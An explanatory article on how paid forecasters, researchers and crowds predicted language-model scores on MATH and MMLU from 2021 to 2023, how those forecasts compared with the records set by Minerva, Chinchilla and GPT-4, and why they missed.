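# Forecasts of MATH, MMLU and other language model benchmarks, compared with the outcomes

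## The benchmarks, the forecasters and how a forecast is scored

Benchmark forecasting means predicting how well AI systems will score on a named test by a named date. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems used to score systems, usually by the percentage solved, and the state of the art is the highest credible score reported by a given date. Since 2021, paid forecasters, AI experts and open crowds have made such predictions for language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Scores on the two best-known tests, MATH and MMLU, rose faster than most of these people expected. How far the forecasters were to blame for that error is harder to judge, because it also depends on what the tests contain, how the organisers worded the forecasting questions and how much doubt the forecasters expressed.

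### MATH, MMLU and QuALITY

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions with full worked solutions. In a typical problem, Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the solver has to count the different pairs he could pick. The answer is 7, because he could pick two yellow marbles or any of six pairs of different colours.

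For each MATH problem, the model writes its final answer inside a box instead of choosing from a list of options. A program compares this answer with the correct one, treating equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. The program doesn't check the working, so a correct answer earns full credit even if the reasoning behind it is wrong.

The best score on MATH in mid-2021 was 6.9%, from a version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and extra training on mathematics exercises. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 5.2%. Models were less accurate when they wrote out their steps before answering. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend of accuracy against model size and found that a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. They called this impractical and thought progress would take new algorithms. They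 also gave six university students 20 MATH problems each, with an hour and no calculator. A student who dislikes mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. These results were most of the evidence available to anyone forecasting MATH that summer.

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, came from much the same team a few months earlier. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) describe 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine. Students collected them from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam. One of the high-school mathematics questions is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23, and the correct answer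 is 76. The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the most likely letter counts as its answer.

Blind guessing earns 25% on MMLU, so the useful range of scores starts there. The best result in the 2020 paper was 48.9%, from a question-answering model called UnifiedQA, while GPT-3 scored 43.9%. By mid-2022 the benchmark's public leaderboard also listed a version of GPT-3 with additional training at 53.9%, so "about 50%" is a fair starting point for mid-2021. Crowd workers without special knowledge scored 34.5%. The often-quoted expert level of 89.8% is an estimate. The team based it on the 95th percentile of real exam takers where it had that figure, and on educated guesses where it did not.

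Some forecasters in 2022 also predicted scores on a third benchmark, QuALITY. It consists of multiple-choice questions about English stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The question writers earned bonuses for questions that a hurried reader gets wrong. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) found that the best model answered 55.4% of the questions correctly, while people answered 93.5% correctly.

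### The record scores

Large companies set the later records. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes Google's Minerva, which set a new record on MATH in 2022. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI raised that record a year later in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives the MMLU scores of DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives those of GPT-4 and the previous record holder, Google's Flan-PaLM.

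| Benchmark | Date | Score | System | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% | GPT-2 with extra mathematics training | Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) |
| MATH | June 2022 | 50.3% | Minerva | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| MATH | by June 2023 | 69.6% | GPT-4 with additional training | Lightman and colleagues |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 48.9% | UnifiedQA | Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) |
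| MMLU | December 2021 | 60.0% | Gopher | *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* |
| MMLU | March 2022 | 67.6% | Chinchilla | *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* |
| MMLU | October 2022 | 75.2% | Flan-PaLM | OpenAI |
| MMLU | March 2023 | 86.4% | GPT-4 | OpenAI |

Minerva passed 50% on MATH with 540 billion parameters, about 23 orders of magnitude fewer than the 2021 extrapolation required for 40%. That extrapolation considered only model size, and it was published with a warning that increasing size alone would not be enough.

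Both tests are now close to saturation, the point at which scores are so near the ceiling that a benchmark no longer separates systems. GPT-4 was already within 3.4 points of the estimated expert level on MMLU. The clearest sign for MATH is the score of a very small model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that a reasoning model (one trained to work through long chains of steps before answering) with about 1.5 billion parameters scored 84.9% on a 500-problem subset of the test. The GPT-2 model that held the record four years earlier, at 6.9%, was the same size.

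### What a forecasting question has to fix

A forecasting question can be scored only if it specifies the benchmark, the date, whose results count and what help the system may have. "Will AI get good at competition mathematics?" is too vague to score. Once the date has passed, the organisers resolve the question, meaning they declare the official outcome.

The MATH questions that forecasters have answered since 2021 counted the highest score reported by 30 June of a given year, either in a paper or through a laboratory's official channel. The model did not have to be publicly available. It could write out its working before answering, and its developers could train it on anything except the test problems. The MMLU rules excluded models trained specifically on MMLU data. The wording was less clear about the use of calculators and code.

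Details such as the number of attempts allowed per problem can change a question's outcome considerably. In the Minerva paper, Lewkowycz and colleagues report that the model scored 33.6% on MATH when it answered each problem once, and 50.3% when it tried each problem 64 times and they took the most common answer. A question that allowed only one attempt would have resolved almost 17 points lower than one that allowed the second method.

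In the second example, the published record before Minerva was still 6.9%, although OpenAI had already made davinci-002 publicly available. Nobody had reported a score for that model until the Google team tested it, and it scored 19.1%. A forecast of the state of the art is therefore partly a forecast of who will run the test and when they will publish, and the record can stay the same for a year while systems improve.

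### How wide was the forecast?

A serious forecast is a probability distribution over possible scores, which a single number can only summarize. The median is the score that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. The 90% credible interval is the range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the outcome. The outcome percentile is the percentage of the distribution that lies below the actual score, so a percentile near 100 means that the forecaster badly underpredicted.

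In an invented example, Ana and Ben both forecast the record score on a benchmark for next June. Each gives a median of 50%. The record turns out to be 70%, so both medians are 20 points too low.

Ana's distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 20 points, so her 90% interval runs from about 17% to 83%. The outcome, 70%, falls at her 84th percentile. She gave a score at least that high roughly one chance in six, so the outcome is only a mild surprise. Ben's standard deviation is 8 points, so his 90% interval runs from about 37% to 63%. The outcome falls above his 99th percentile. He gave a score that high about one chance in 160, so he should probably rethink how he forecasts.

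Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often events occur, and judging it takes many forecasts, not one result. A well-calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals contain the outcome about nine times in ten. The percentiles at which the outcomes fall in the forecast distributions also spread evenly between 0 and 100. If they cluster near 100, the forecaster systematically predicts too low.

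Calibration is hard to check with benchmark forecasts because one new model can raise several records at once. The paper that reported Minerva's record on MATH also reported that the model raised the best score on the science and mathematics part of MMLU from 54.9% to 75.0%. When two forecasts miss for the same reason, they are weaker evidence of bad calibration than two independent misses.

### Scoring rules

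Ana could state an interval from 0% to 100% every time and never be wrong, so a scoring rule has to reward narrow intervals and penalize them when they miss the outcome.

The most obvious way to reward forecasters, paying them in proportion to the probability they gave to whatever happens, encourages them to exaggerate. Suppose Clara believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she states 70%, she can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 of the maximum payment. If she claims to be certain, she can expect 0.70.

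A proper scoring rule is one under which forecasters expect their best score when they state exactly what they believe. It does this by making each step towards certainty cost more when the forecaster turns out wrong than it gains when the forecaster turns out right, with the balance struck at the honest probability. The best-known example is the log score:

score = ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and ln is the natural logarithm. A perfect score is 0, and all other scores are negative. Clara now expects a score of about −0.61 if she states 70% and about −0.76 if she states 90%. If she claims certainty, she has a 30% chance of scoring minus infinity.

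For a forecast over a whole range of scores, p is the height of the forecaster's curve at the actual result. At 70%, Ana's curve gives a log score of −4.4 and Ben's gives −6.1. With curves, only the difference between two forecasters' scores on the same question is meaningful. If the record had been exactly 50%, Ben's more confident forecast would have scored better than Ana's, at −3.0 against −3.9.

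A score is also hard to interpret without other forecasters' scores to compare it with. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post about competitions between human and machine forecasters, uses the example of sunrises to show that a forecaster who gets every question right may only have had easy questions. Forecasters therefore need to be compared on the same questions, and the choice of forecasters matters a good deal.

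### The forecasters

The first group to forecast MATH and MMLU in earnest were paid forecasters who compete for prize money on a commercial site called Hypermind. Later writers have not always described them carefully. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* includes the average prediction of 73 of them beside Chinchilla's MMLU score. It calls them "competitive human forecasters" in a table caption, but refers to "the expert forecast" in the main text. Forecasting for money is a different skill from building language models, and someone who reads only the main text may think that AI researchers made the prediction.

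Superforecasters are generalists with a strong measured record of forecasting, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions. They took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute credits them with accuracy "over short time horizons", and two years is already somewhat long for that description.

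The other half of that tournament consisted of domain experts. The XPT also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and a specialist in pathogens has no particular expertise in MATH scores. When the Forecasting Research Institute compares the two groups in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, it therefore uses experts only on questions within their own field. The institute also recruited a sample of educated members of the public for comparison.

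Anyone may submit a forecast on the website Metaculus, which combines the forecasts into a "community prediction". Metaculus also has a separate panel of Pro Forecasters, whom Astral Codex Ten describes as top professionals, so "Metaculus predicted" can refer to either. Across the XPT questions with known outcomes, most of them not about AI, the Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance. A crowd's combined forecast therefore has a large advantage over a single expert's.

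Self-selected survey respondents are people who answered an open invitation. The main example is a survey of expectations for 2025 that the website AI Digest advertised on X and in its newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports 421 respondents and describes them as "pretty junior", though 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI. People who follow AI news closely enough to volunteer probably expect faster progress than most, so if they do well in a fast year, it is hard to tell whether they were skilled or were already inclined to expect fast progress.

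A developer can forecast its own model's performance using information that none of these groups had. While GPT-4 was still in training, OpenAI predicted its pass rate on most of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, by extrapolating from smaller models that had used at most a thousandth of the computing power. The predictions came close, except mainly on the easiest problems, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. But OpenAI knew which model it was training and how large the run would be, while outsiders also had to guess those details for every laboratory.

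## The 2021 Hypermind prize contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt commissioned the first serious forecasts of MATH and MMLU, both of which his research group at the University of California, Berkeley had helped to build. Hypermind ran the forecasting as a prize contest called Arising Intelligence, and Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, paid for it. Entries closed at the end of September.

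Steinhardt chose four benchmarks for the contest: MATH, MMLU and two tests of computer vision. In Something Something v2, a system has to recognise the action in a short video clip, such as someone pushing an object from left to right. The other test was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, including cats and trucks. Robust accuracy is the percentage of photographs that a system still classifies correctly after an attacker has slightly altered the pixels to fool it.

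For each benchmark, participants gave a probability distribution for the record score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes across the four dates, and 60 to 70 people took part. Two further questions about computing power brought the total prize money to $30,000. Hypermind offered more for later dates, from $3,000 for 2022 to $12,000 for 2025.

The prize fund was fixed, so anything one participant won reduced what was left for the others. Eli Lifland, who took part, complained at the time that this gave people no reason to share their thinking, and that the question pages had very little discussion. As a result, the crowd published few arguments for its forecasts, and even Steinhardt wondered how it had arrived at some of its numbers.

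### Results in June 2022

| Benchmark | Crowd's forecast | Result | Result minus forecast | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points | Yes |

The MATH and MMLU results were both far above the ranges the crowd thought likely. The miss on MATH was more than four times as large as the miss on MMLU, even when measured in log-odds, a scale that allows for points being harder to gain near 0% and 100%.

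Two of the four results fell outside the 90% intervals. If the questions were unrelated, a well-calibrated forecaster would have two or more such misses only about 5% of the time. But these questions were related, since both misses came from large language models that Google and its sister company DeepMind announced within about three months of each other.

The crowd overpredicted only robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, by 3.8 points. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, because he regards robustness as a safety property and it seemed to be improving slowly while capabilities improved quickly. But a single benchmark is weak evidence for that, and the error was well within the forecasters' stated uncertainty. The result is more useful for judging the forecasters, since it suggests they didn't underestimate progress in every kind of AI research. On both vision benchmarks, they came within four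 points.

The crowd expected the MMLU record to rise by roughly seven points, from about 50%, by June 2022. According to Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022), Gopher passed the forecast level on 8 December 2021, some ten weeks after entries closed, and Chinchilla set the final record on 29 March 2022. (Steinhardt's figure for Chinchilla is 0.1 points below DeepMind's own.) The MMLU question would have resolved at the same number on any day in the three months before the deadline, whereas a single day made a very large difference to the MATH result.

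### Minerva and the resolution date

On 30 June 2022, the day the MATH question resolved, Google published Minerva's score of 50.3%. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence.

On 29 June the published record was still 6.9%, set by the GPT-2 model of March 2021. If the question had resolved that day, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been almost six points too high, and the contest's four forecasts would have been split between two that were too high and two that were too low.

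The one other candidate for the record was a 2021 result from Drori and colleagues, who tested davinci-002 on 90 problems from MATH. They changed how the problems were presented, and Lewkowycz and colleagues found the results difficult to compare with their own. A score on 90 altered problems does not set a record for the whole test, so 6.9% is the right figure for the day before.

The Google team's own tests make it possible to see what other rules would have done to the result:

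| Score used to resolve the question | Result | Crowd's forecast of 12.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Published record on 29 June 2022 | 6.9% | 5.8 points too high |
| davinci-002, if someone had tested it earlier | 19.1% | 6.4 points too low |
| Minerva, one answer per problem | 33.6% | 20.9 points too low |
| Minerva, most common of 64 answers (official result) | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |

The size of the 2022 miss therefore depends heavily on the date and on the method of testing. But the deadline alone does not explain the miss. Google had built Minerva before announcing it, and a deadline of 29 June would only have moved the miss to the 2023 question, for which the crowd had forecast 21%.

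Minerva began as PaLM, a general-purpose Google language model of the same size, which scored 8.8% on MATH. Lewkowycz and colleagues then trained PaLM further on technical text, about half of it from web pages containing formulas and half from scientific papers. They kept the mathematical notation in the web pages, which programs that collect training text often remove. For the test, they gave the model four worked examples and had it write out its solution step by step, without a calculator.

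This brought the score to 33.6%, and voting among 64 answers added the rest. Voting works because a model's wrong answers tend to differ from one another, while its correct solutions all reach the same answer.

The jump came mainly from several fairly simple improvements aimed at mathematics, not from model size. The smallest version of Minerva, with only about 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1% with one attempt per problem, already above the crowd's forecast of 12.7%. With voting it scored 25.4%. PaLM was more than 60 times as large but had none of the extra mathematical training, and it fell short of the forecast. Someone who had thought only about how fast language models would grow might well have considered the forecast generous. The crowd failed to anticipate that a well-funded team would target mathematics and apply these improvements all at once.

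They had some excuse, because the papers that Lewkowycz and colleagues cite for voting and for their style of step-by-step prompting date from 2022, after the contest had closed. The evidence available in 2021 was even misleading, since Hendrycks and colleagues had found that models became less accurate when they wrote out their steps before answering.

### The crowd's path to 2025

The crowd had forecast accelerating progress on MATH. The later records show how far it still fell short:

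| 30 June | Crowd's forecast in 2021 | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% |
| 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

The 2023 figure is the official outcome of the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, which copied Hypermind's rules. The 94.8% comes from *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, a 2021 Metaculus question about the best score before 1 January 2025. Because a record can't fall, each score is also a minimum for later dates.

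The record came within two points of the crowd's 2025 forecast three years early, and a year later it was far above that forecast. Hypermind's forecasters had revised their 2023 median to 64.1% by then, but their original forecasts show what they believed before they saw Minerva.

In August 2021, however, Steinhardt thought the crowd was too optimistic. He believed that most people would solve fewer than half of the problems, and he had expected MATH to stay hard for some time. He wrote that he would be impressed by a system that solved more than half of the problems and very impressed by one that solved 80%. He extrapolated the crowd's curve to about 80% by 2028, which seemed "wild" to him. The record passed 80% more than three years before 2028.

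Steinhardt didn't publish his own numerical forecast, but he wrote that his range would have been wide and that he wasn't sure it would have included 50% by 2025. He assumed that the forecasters were right and he was wrong, and said he now expected faster progress over the next four years than he had before.

Lifland thought Steinhardt was mistaken to defer to the crowd. Anybody could enter the contest, so Steinhardt had no strong reason to trust the crowd over his own judgement. The argument was sensible, but deferring moved Steinhardt's forecast closer to the outcome, and going further than the crowd would have moved it closer still.

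The crowd was also far too confident. Its forecast for 2025 ranged from roughly 40% to 60%, which is very narrow for a four-year forecast of a benchmark only a few months old. Steinhardt warned when he published the forecast that Hypermind's software might have made the range artificially narrow.

### Pay, the width limit and skill

In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), a talk to a workshop on AI and mathematics, Steinhardt said that progress on MATH had been much faster than the forecasters predicted. That could mean that the progress was surprising or that the forecasts were poor. He had already considered several excuses for the forecasters and thought the progress was surprising even after allowing for them. These excuses don't apply equally to MATH and MMLU.

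The pay was low. Steinhardt put the average at about $80 per participant for each benchmark, or $20 for each date. The figure for 2022 was lower still, because the prizes favoured later years. If Hypermind divided the $3,000 for 2022 evenly among the six questions, each question had $500 in prizes, or less than $8 per participant. That gave participants little incentive to spend long researching the future of machine learning. But the prizes for 2025 were four times as large, and the crowd badly underpredicted MATH for that date too.

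For comparison, Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast how well AI systems would do on MATH in 2026. This was five times the estimated 2022 pot for a single question. The group's members used different software that let them draw any distribution they liked, so neither low pay nor Hypermind's interface can explain their forecast.

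Minerva's 50.3% in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026, so the group had given only about a one-in-four chance that the record would be higher than that in 2026. Steinhardt presumed that the score would have been much further out in the tail of a Samotsvety forecast for 2022, though he hadn't asked for one. Samotsvety's forecasters were better paid than the Hypermind crowd and more interested in AI, but their forecast was more pessimistic. Their median for 2026 must have been no higher than 50.3%, while the crowd's median was 52% for a year earlier.

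A more serious excuse is that Hypermind's software capped the standard deviation of each participant's distribution, with a cap that varied from question to question. Lifland complained in 2021, before anyone knew the results. He wrote that the limits seemed arbitrary, that they made his forecasts and the crowd's much narrower than they should have been, and that readers should pay attention mainly to his medians. Because the cap limited how much uncertainty participants could express, the results are weak evidence about whether they were overconfident.

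When the 2022 results came in, Steinhardt used Lifland's forecasts to argue that the cap hadn't mattered much. He said that Lifland had not complained about the cap on the MATH question for 2022, and that Minerva's score was an even bigger outlier for Lifland than for the crowd. Lifland replied with several corrections, including that the chart Steinhardt had reproduced belonged to a different question. He admitted, though, that his actual MATH forecast was not much better and called it "quite poor".

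He hadn't reached the maximum standard deviation on MATH, but the software still constrained his forecast because, unlike Metaculus, it didn't let him combine several curves into one. If it had, he would probably have put more weight on high scores, but he was 90% sure that a score of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

He was much less sure about MMLU. He gave a 40% chance that a looser cap would have brought the result inside his 90% interval, and thought the same might be true of the crowd. In his notes from the time, he asked, "Why is the max SD so low???"

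A simple calculation supports the distinction. A bell curve centred on 57.1% would need a standard deviation of 6.3 points to put the MMLU result at its 95th percentile, which seems a reasonable amount of uncertainty about the best score on a new test nine months ahead. For MATH, the required standard deviation is almost 23 points, and a bell curve that wide, centred on 12.7%, would put nearly 30% of its probability on scores below zero. Only a skewed distribution with a long tail towards high scores could have allowed for Minerva's score, and forecasters would have needed some reason to choose one.

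If the cap did cause the MMLU miss, only one result in four would count against the crowd as a miss outside its 90% interval. A well-calibrated forecaster would have at least one such miss in four about a third of the time. The only evidence against the crowd in 2022 would then be MATH, where the miss was huge but depended on a paper that appeared on the last possible day.

The software may also have been a problem. In a comment on Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), someone who had taken part in Hypermind forecasting recalled that the site displayed the current score beside the question. The commenter guessed that this had lowered the less informed forecasters' predictions, which is plausible, but nobody tested it.

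The remaining possibility is that the participants weren't good enough. Steinhardt later moved some way towards this view, saying that Hypermind's forecasters seemed not to be especially good at AI questions, or else weren't trying hard. Lifland is a counterexample, because he had a strong forecasting record but was more pessimistic than the Hypermind crowd about both MATH and MMLU. In his *Personal Forecasting Retrospective 2020 2022* (2022), he reports that he ranked first on INFER, another forecasting site, and ninth on Metaculus.

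Lifland missed badly on two questions but still finished 70th out of 146 in the contest's 2022 ranking, so many others very likely missed badly as well. The ranking includes far more people than the 60 to 70 participants Steinhardt counted, perhaps because many people answered only some of the questions.

Lifland's record on Metaculus also suggests that the Hypermind cap wasn't the only reason for narrow forecasts. Metaculus gave him more freedom, but when he checked his numerical forecasts there, he found that his tails were still too short, with too many results landing in the most surprising 5% of his distributions. His yes-or-no forecasts didn't have this problem, so drawing a good distribution over a range of values seems to be a separate skill, which even strong forecasters may lack.

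The Lifland and Samotsvety forecasts are the best evidence against all three excuses, but they aren't fully independent, because Lifland was a member of Samotsvety. At least some of the forecasters therefore knew each other's thinking, and they may have shared doubts about how quickly language models would learn mathematics.

### What the forecasters overlooked

Lifland blamed his reasoning more than the software. He had underestimated how many easy improvements remained, and how many people would look for them once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models. He also thought he should have given more weight to the rapid progress on other new language benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, models had overtaken the human score in about a year and a half.

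Owain Evans, an AI researcher, made a similar argument when he discussed the results with Steinhardt. He cited LAMBADA, where the best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. The rise on MATH was very similar but took longer. Evans suggested collecting many such histories and using them as a starting point for forecasts of new benchmarks.

He also argued that the low starting score should have made forecasters less certain. By mid-2021 researchers had tried only a couple of models on MATH, with few ways of prompting or training them. A score of 6.9% might have meant that the problems were far beyond language models, or just that the models couldn't yet do basic arithmetic reliably. In the second case, one improvement could let models solve many more problems at once. Evans thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance.

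He acknowledged that he was saying this with hindsight. LAMBADA and SuperGLUE are also examples that people remembered after a year of rapid progress, and a fair sample would have to include benchmarks on which scores barely moved. Still, a forecaster who didn't foresee Minerva could have kept a median of 12.7% and added a long tail towards high scores, because so few people had yet tried to do well on the test.

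### Would AI researchers have done worse?

In July 2022, Steinhardt claimed that the typical machine-learning researcher would have predicted even less progress than the crowd did. He acknowledged that he had no registered forecasts from researchers to support this. He reasoned that he had found the crowd's MATH forecasts surprisingly high, and that he generally expected faster progress than most of his colleagues, so they would presumably have been even further off. Some of his students thought he was much more bullish than other researchers, while he considered himself "somewhat" more bullish.

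Steinhardt recalled that when his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. He admitted that he had worried about this himself.

This evidence is compatible with his claim but very thin, because one researcher's reaction and a remark about a dataset can't establish the median forecast of an entire field. A lower median also wouldn't necessarily have meant a worse forecast. Steinhardt said that his own estimate would have been highly uncertain, and a wide distribution around 10% could have received a better log score on MATH than a narrow one around 12.7%, but nobody can tell without the distributions.

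Steinhardt invited researchers who wanted to defend their reputations to register forecasts for the following year. After some did, he viewed experts more favourably. He explained in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the expert "forecasts" he'd had in mind in 2022 were informal hallway conversations.

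## The second round: forecasts made in 2022 for mid-2023

By July 2022, the Hypermind crowd's original forecasts for June 2023 were already too low. Minerva had just scored more than twice the 21% forecast for MATH. Chinchilla had beaten the 63.4% forecast for MMLU fifteen months before the deadline, as DeepMind pointed out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*.

Forecasters tried the same two questions again, knowing how badly the first attempt had gone. Metaculus opened its MATH question on 4 July 2022, four days after Google published Minerva's score. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts on 17 July. Hypermind took revised forecasts until 14 August, so its participants had four more weeks than he did and could read his reasoning first. Some people changed their minds a good deal. Lifland, for example, writes in his *Personal forecasting retrospective* that he moved his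 median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033.

The second round kept Hypermind's rules. For MMLU, Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* uses a public leaderboard to settle doubtful cases. For MATH, Steinhardt was the judge. He admitted that this was "a bit sketchy" now that he was also a forecaster, but he expected the answer to be clear.

### Medians and widths

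| Forecast | MATH median | Error | MMLU median | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, July 2022 | 64.1% | 5.5 points too low | 72.5% | 13.9 points too low |
| Steinhardt, 17 July 2022 | 73% | 3.4 points too high | 82% | 4.4 points too low |
| Metaculus, 17 July 2022 | 74% | 4.4 points too high | about 83% | about 3.4 points too low |
| Result, 30 June 2023 | 69.6% | | 86.4% | |

The Metaculus median for MMLU comes from a reader's comment, but it fits Steinhardt's remark that the crowd's forecast was very similar to his.

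Steinhardt gave an 80% chance that the MATH record would be between 55% and 90%, and the result was at his 41st percentile. For MMLU, he gave a 50% chance of a score between 77% and 89%, and the result was at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd was slightly more optimistic. It gave a 25% chance of a MATH score above 83%, while Steinhardt gave the same chance to a score above about 82%. He later ranked the crowd a little ahead of himself, but a difference of about one point on each benchmark is too small to mean much.

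Steinhardt thought Hypermind had done best on MATH, because its forecast was narrower than the other two and still covered the result. On MMLU, the result was far outside Hypermind's distribution. Under a log score, a miss like that loses much more than a narrow, accurate forecast gains. For example, if Hypermind gave the MATH result twice the probability density that Steinhardt did, it would score about 0.7 higher than him on that question, but if it gave the MMLU result a hundredth of his density, it would score 4.6 lower.

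Hypermind's MMLU forecasts became less accurate. Its median was 10.4 points too low in the first round and 13.9 points too low in the second, and the error in log-odds roughly doubled. After Minerva, its forecasters had raised their 2023 forecast for MATH by 43 points, but they still expected MMLU to improve by only five points in a year, although the record had just risen by at least 13.

Steinhardt wrote in July 2022, before the outcome was known, that the forecast of 72.5% seemed too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%.

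Hypermind's forecast was also too narrow. The middle half of Steinhardt's MMLU forecast covered 12 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9 in a normal distribution. If Hypermind's forecast had been that wide around the same median, the result would have fallen at roughly the 94th percentile, just inside the 90% interval. The crowd would still have been too pessimistic, but it wouldn't have considered the outcome nearly impossible.

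### How Steinhardt reached 73% on MATH

Steinhardt's research group made the forecasts in a one-hour meeting. The members listed considerations, looked up figures, made initial forecasts, and then discussed and revised them.

For MATH, Steinhardt mainly listed ways to improve on Minerva. The largest potential gain was from a better method of choosing among a model's answers. Minerva chose by majority vote, but its 62-billion-parameter version produced at least one correct solution in 256 attempts on at least 68% of problems, about 25 percentage points above its score with voting. A system that could recognise its own correct solutions would gain some of those points. Steinhardt could easily imagine a gain of 8 points and thought 25 was the most anyone could expect.

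He based another item on DeepMind's Chinchilla results, which implied that PaLM, the model underneath Minerva, had seen too little text for its size. A better-trained PaLM would perform about as well as one four times as large. The biggest Minerva had 8.7 times as many parameters as the 62-billion version and scored 7 points higher. If every doubling in size adds the same number of points, a fourfold increase adds:

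7 × ln 4 / ln 8.7 ≈ 4.5 points

Steinhardt put down about 4, and noted that such a model would be expensive and might never appear.

The remaining estimates were rougher. Google had trained Minerva on only 26 billion of the 38.5 billion tokens of technical text it had collected, so more of this training might add 5 points. Better prompts for step-by-step working might add 3 to 5 points, or perhaps 10. A larger model might add a couple more points.

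The middle estimates add up to about 23 points. Steinhardt didn't expect every improvement to happen, so he forecast a median gain of 21 points, to a record of 71%, if a large organisation tried to beat Minerva. He put the 25th percentile at 14 points and the 80th at 28.

He checked this against the trend. The record had risen by almost 3 points a month since March 2021, and the same pace for another year would bring it to 85.1%. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early jump, so he guessed that the MATH record would rise at 60% of its previous pace, which also gave 71%. Minerva's mistakes suggested that fixing its calculation errors would add around 15 points, and he thought most of them would be easy to fix.

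Steinhardt also allowed for the possibility that nobody would publish a better result. He counted six record-setting general language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models appear at random at a steady average rate, the chance of a year without any is e^(−1.7), or 18%. He guessed a rate of 1.1 a year for papers aimed at mathematics, which gives a 33% chance of none. Multiplying the two gives a 6% chance of a year with neither. He doubled this to 12% because both kinds of research would probably slow down together and because a laboratory with a better model might not test it on MATH.

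He combined all this by intuition and arrived at a median of 71%, then raised it to 73% after seeing that Metaculus was at 74%. The change moved him slightly further from the eventual outcome, from 1.4 points too high to 3.4, whereas trusting a crowd in 2021 had moved him closer. Because he had adjusted towards Metaculus, his forecast and the crowd's aren't two independent successes.

### What raised the score

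The new record came from the version of GPT-4 that Lightman and colleagues had trained further. Steinhardt later went back to his list and guessed how much each source of improvement had contributed. He put the total at 18 points, although the two records are 19.3 points apart.

| Source of improvement | Expected gain, July 2022 | Steinhardt's guess at the actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better choice among answers than majority vote | 8, at most 25 | none that counted |
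| Specialised training on more mathematics | about 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step working | 3 to 5, at most 10 | 8 |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 4, if anyone did it | 4 |
| Larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More general training text | not on the list | 2 |
| Total | 21 (median) | 18 |

The right-hand column is guesswork throughout. OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size or training data, so outsiders can't check the figures for either.

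The largest entry, 8 points for step-by-step working, is also indirect, because it comes from a different model and a much easier test. Lightman and colleagues had GPT-4 write solutions to MATH's training problems, kept the ones with the right final answer, and trained the model on them once. They did this only to teach it to put each step on its own line, so that people could label the steps as right or wrong. Steinhardt suspected that the training had also made the model more accurate. His evidence was a similar experiment by Huang and colleagues, who raised another model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 74% to 82%.

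The entry is negative because Lightman and colleagues used less mathematical text for specialised training, about 1.5 billion tokens compared with Minerva's 26 billion. But they reported filtering it carefully, and GPT-4 may have seen a lot of mathematics in its general training, so even the sign of this entry is uncertain.

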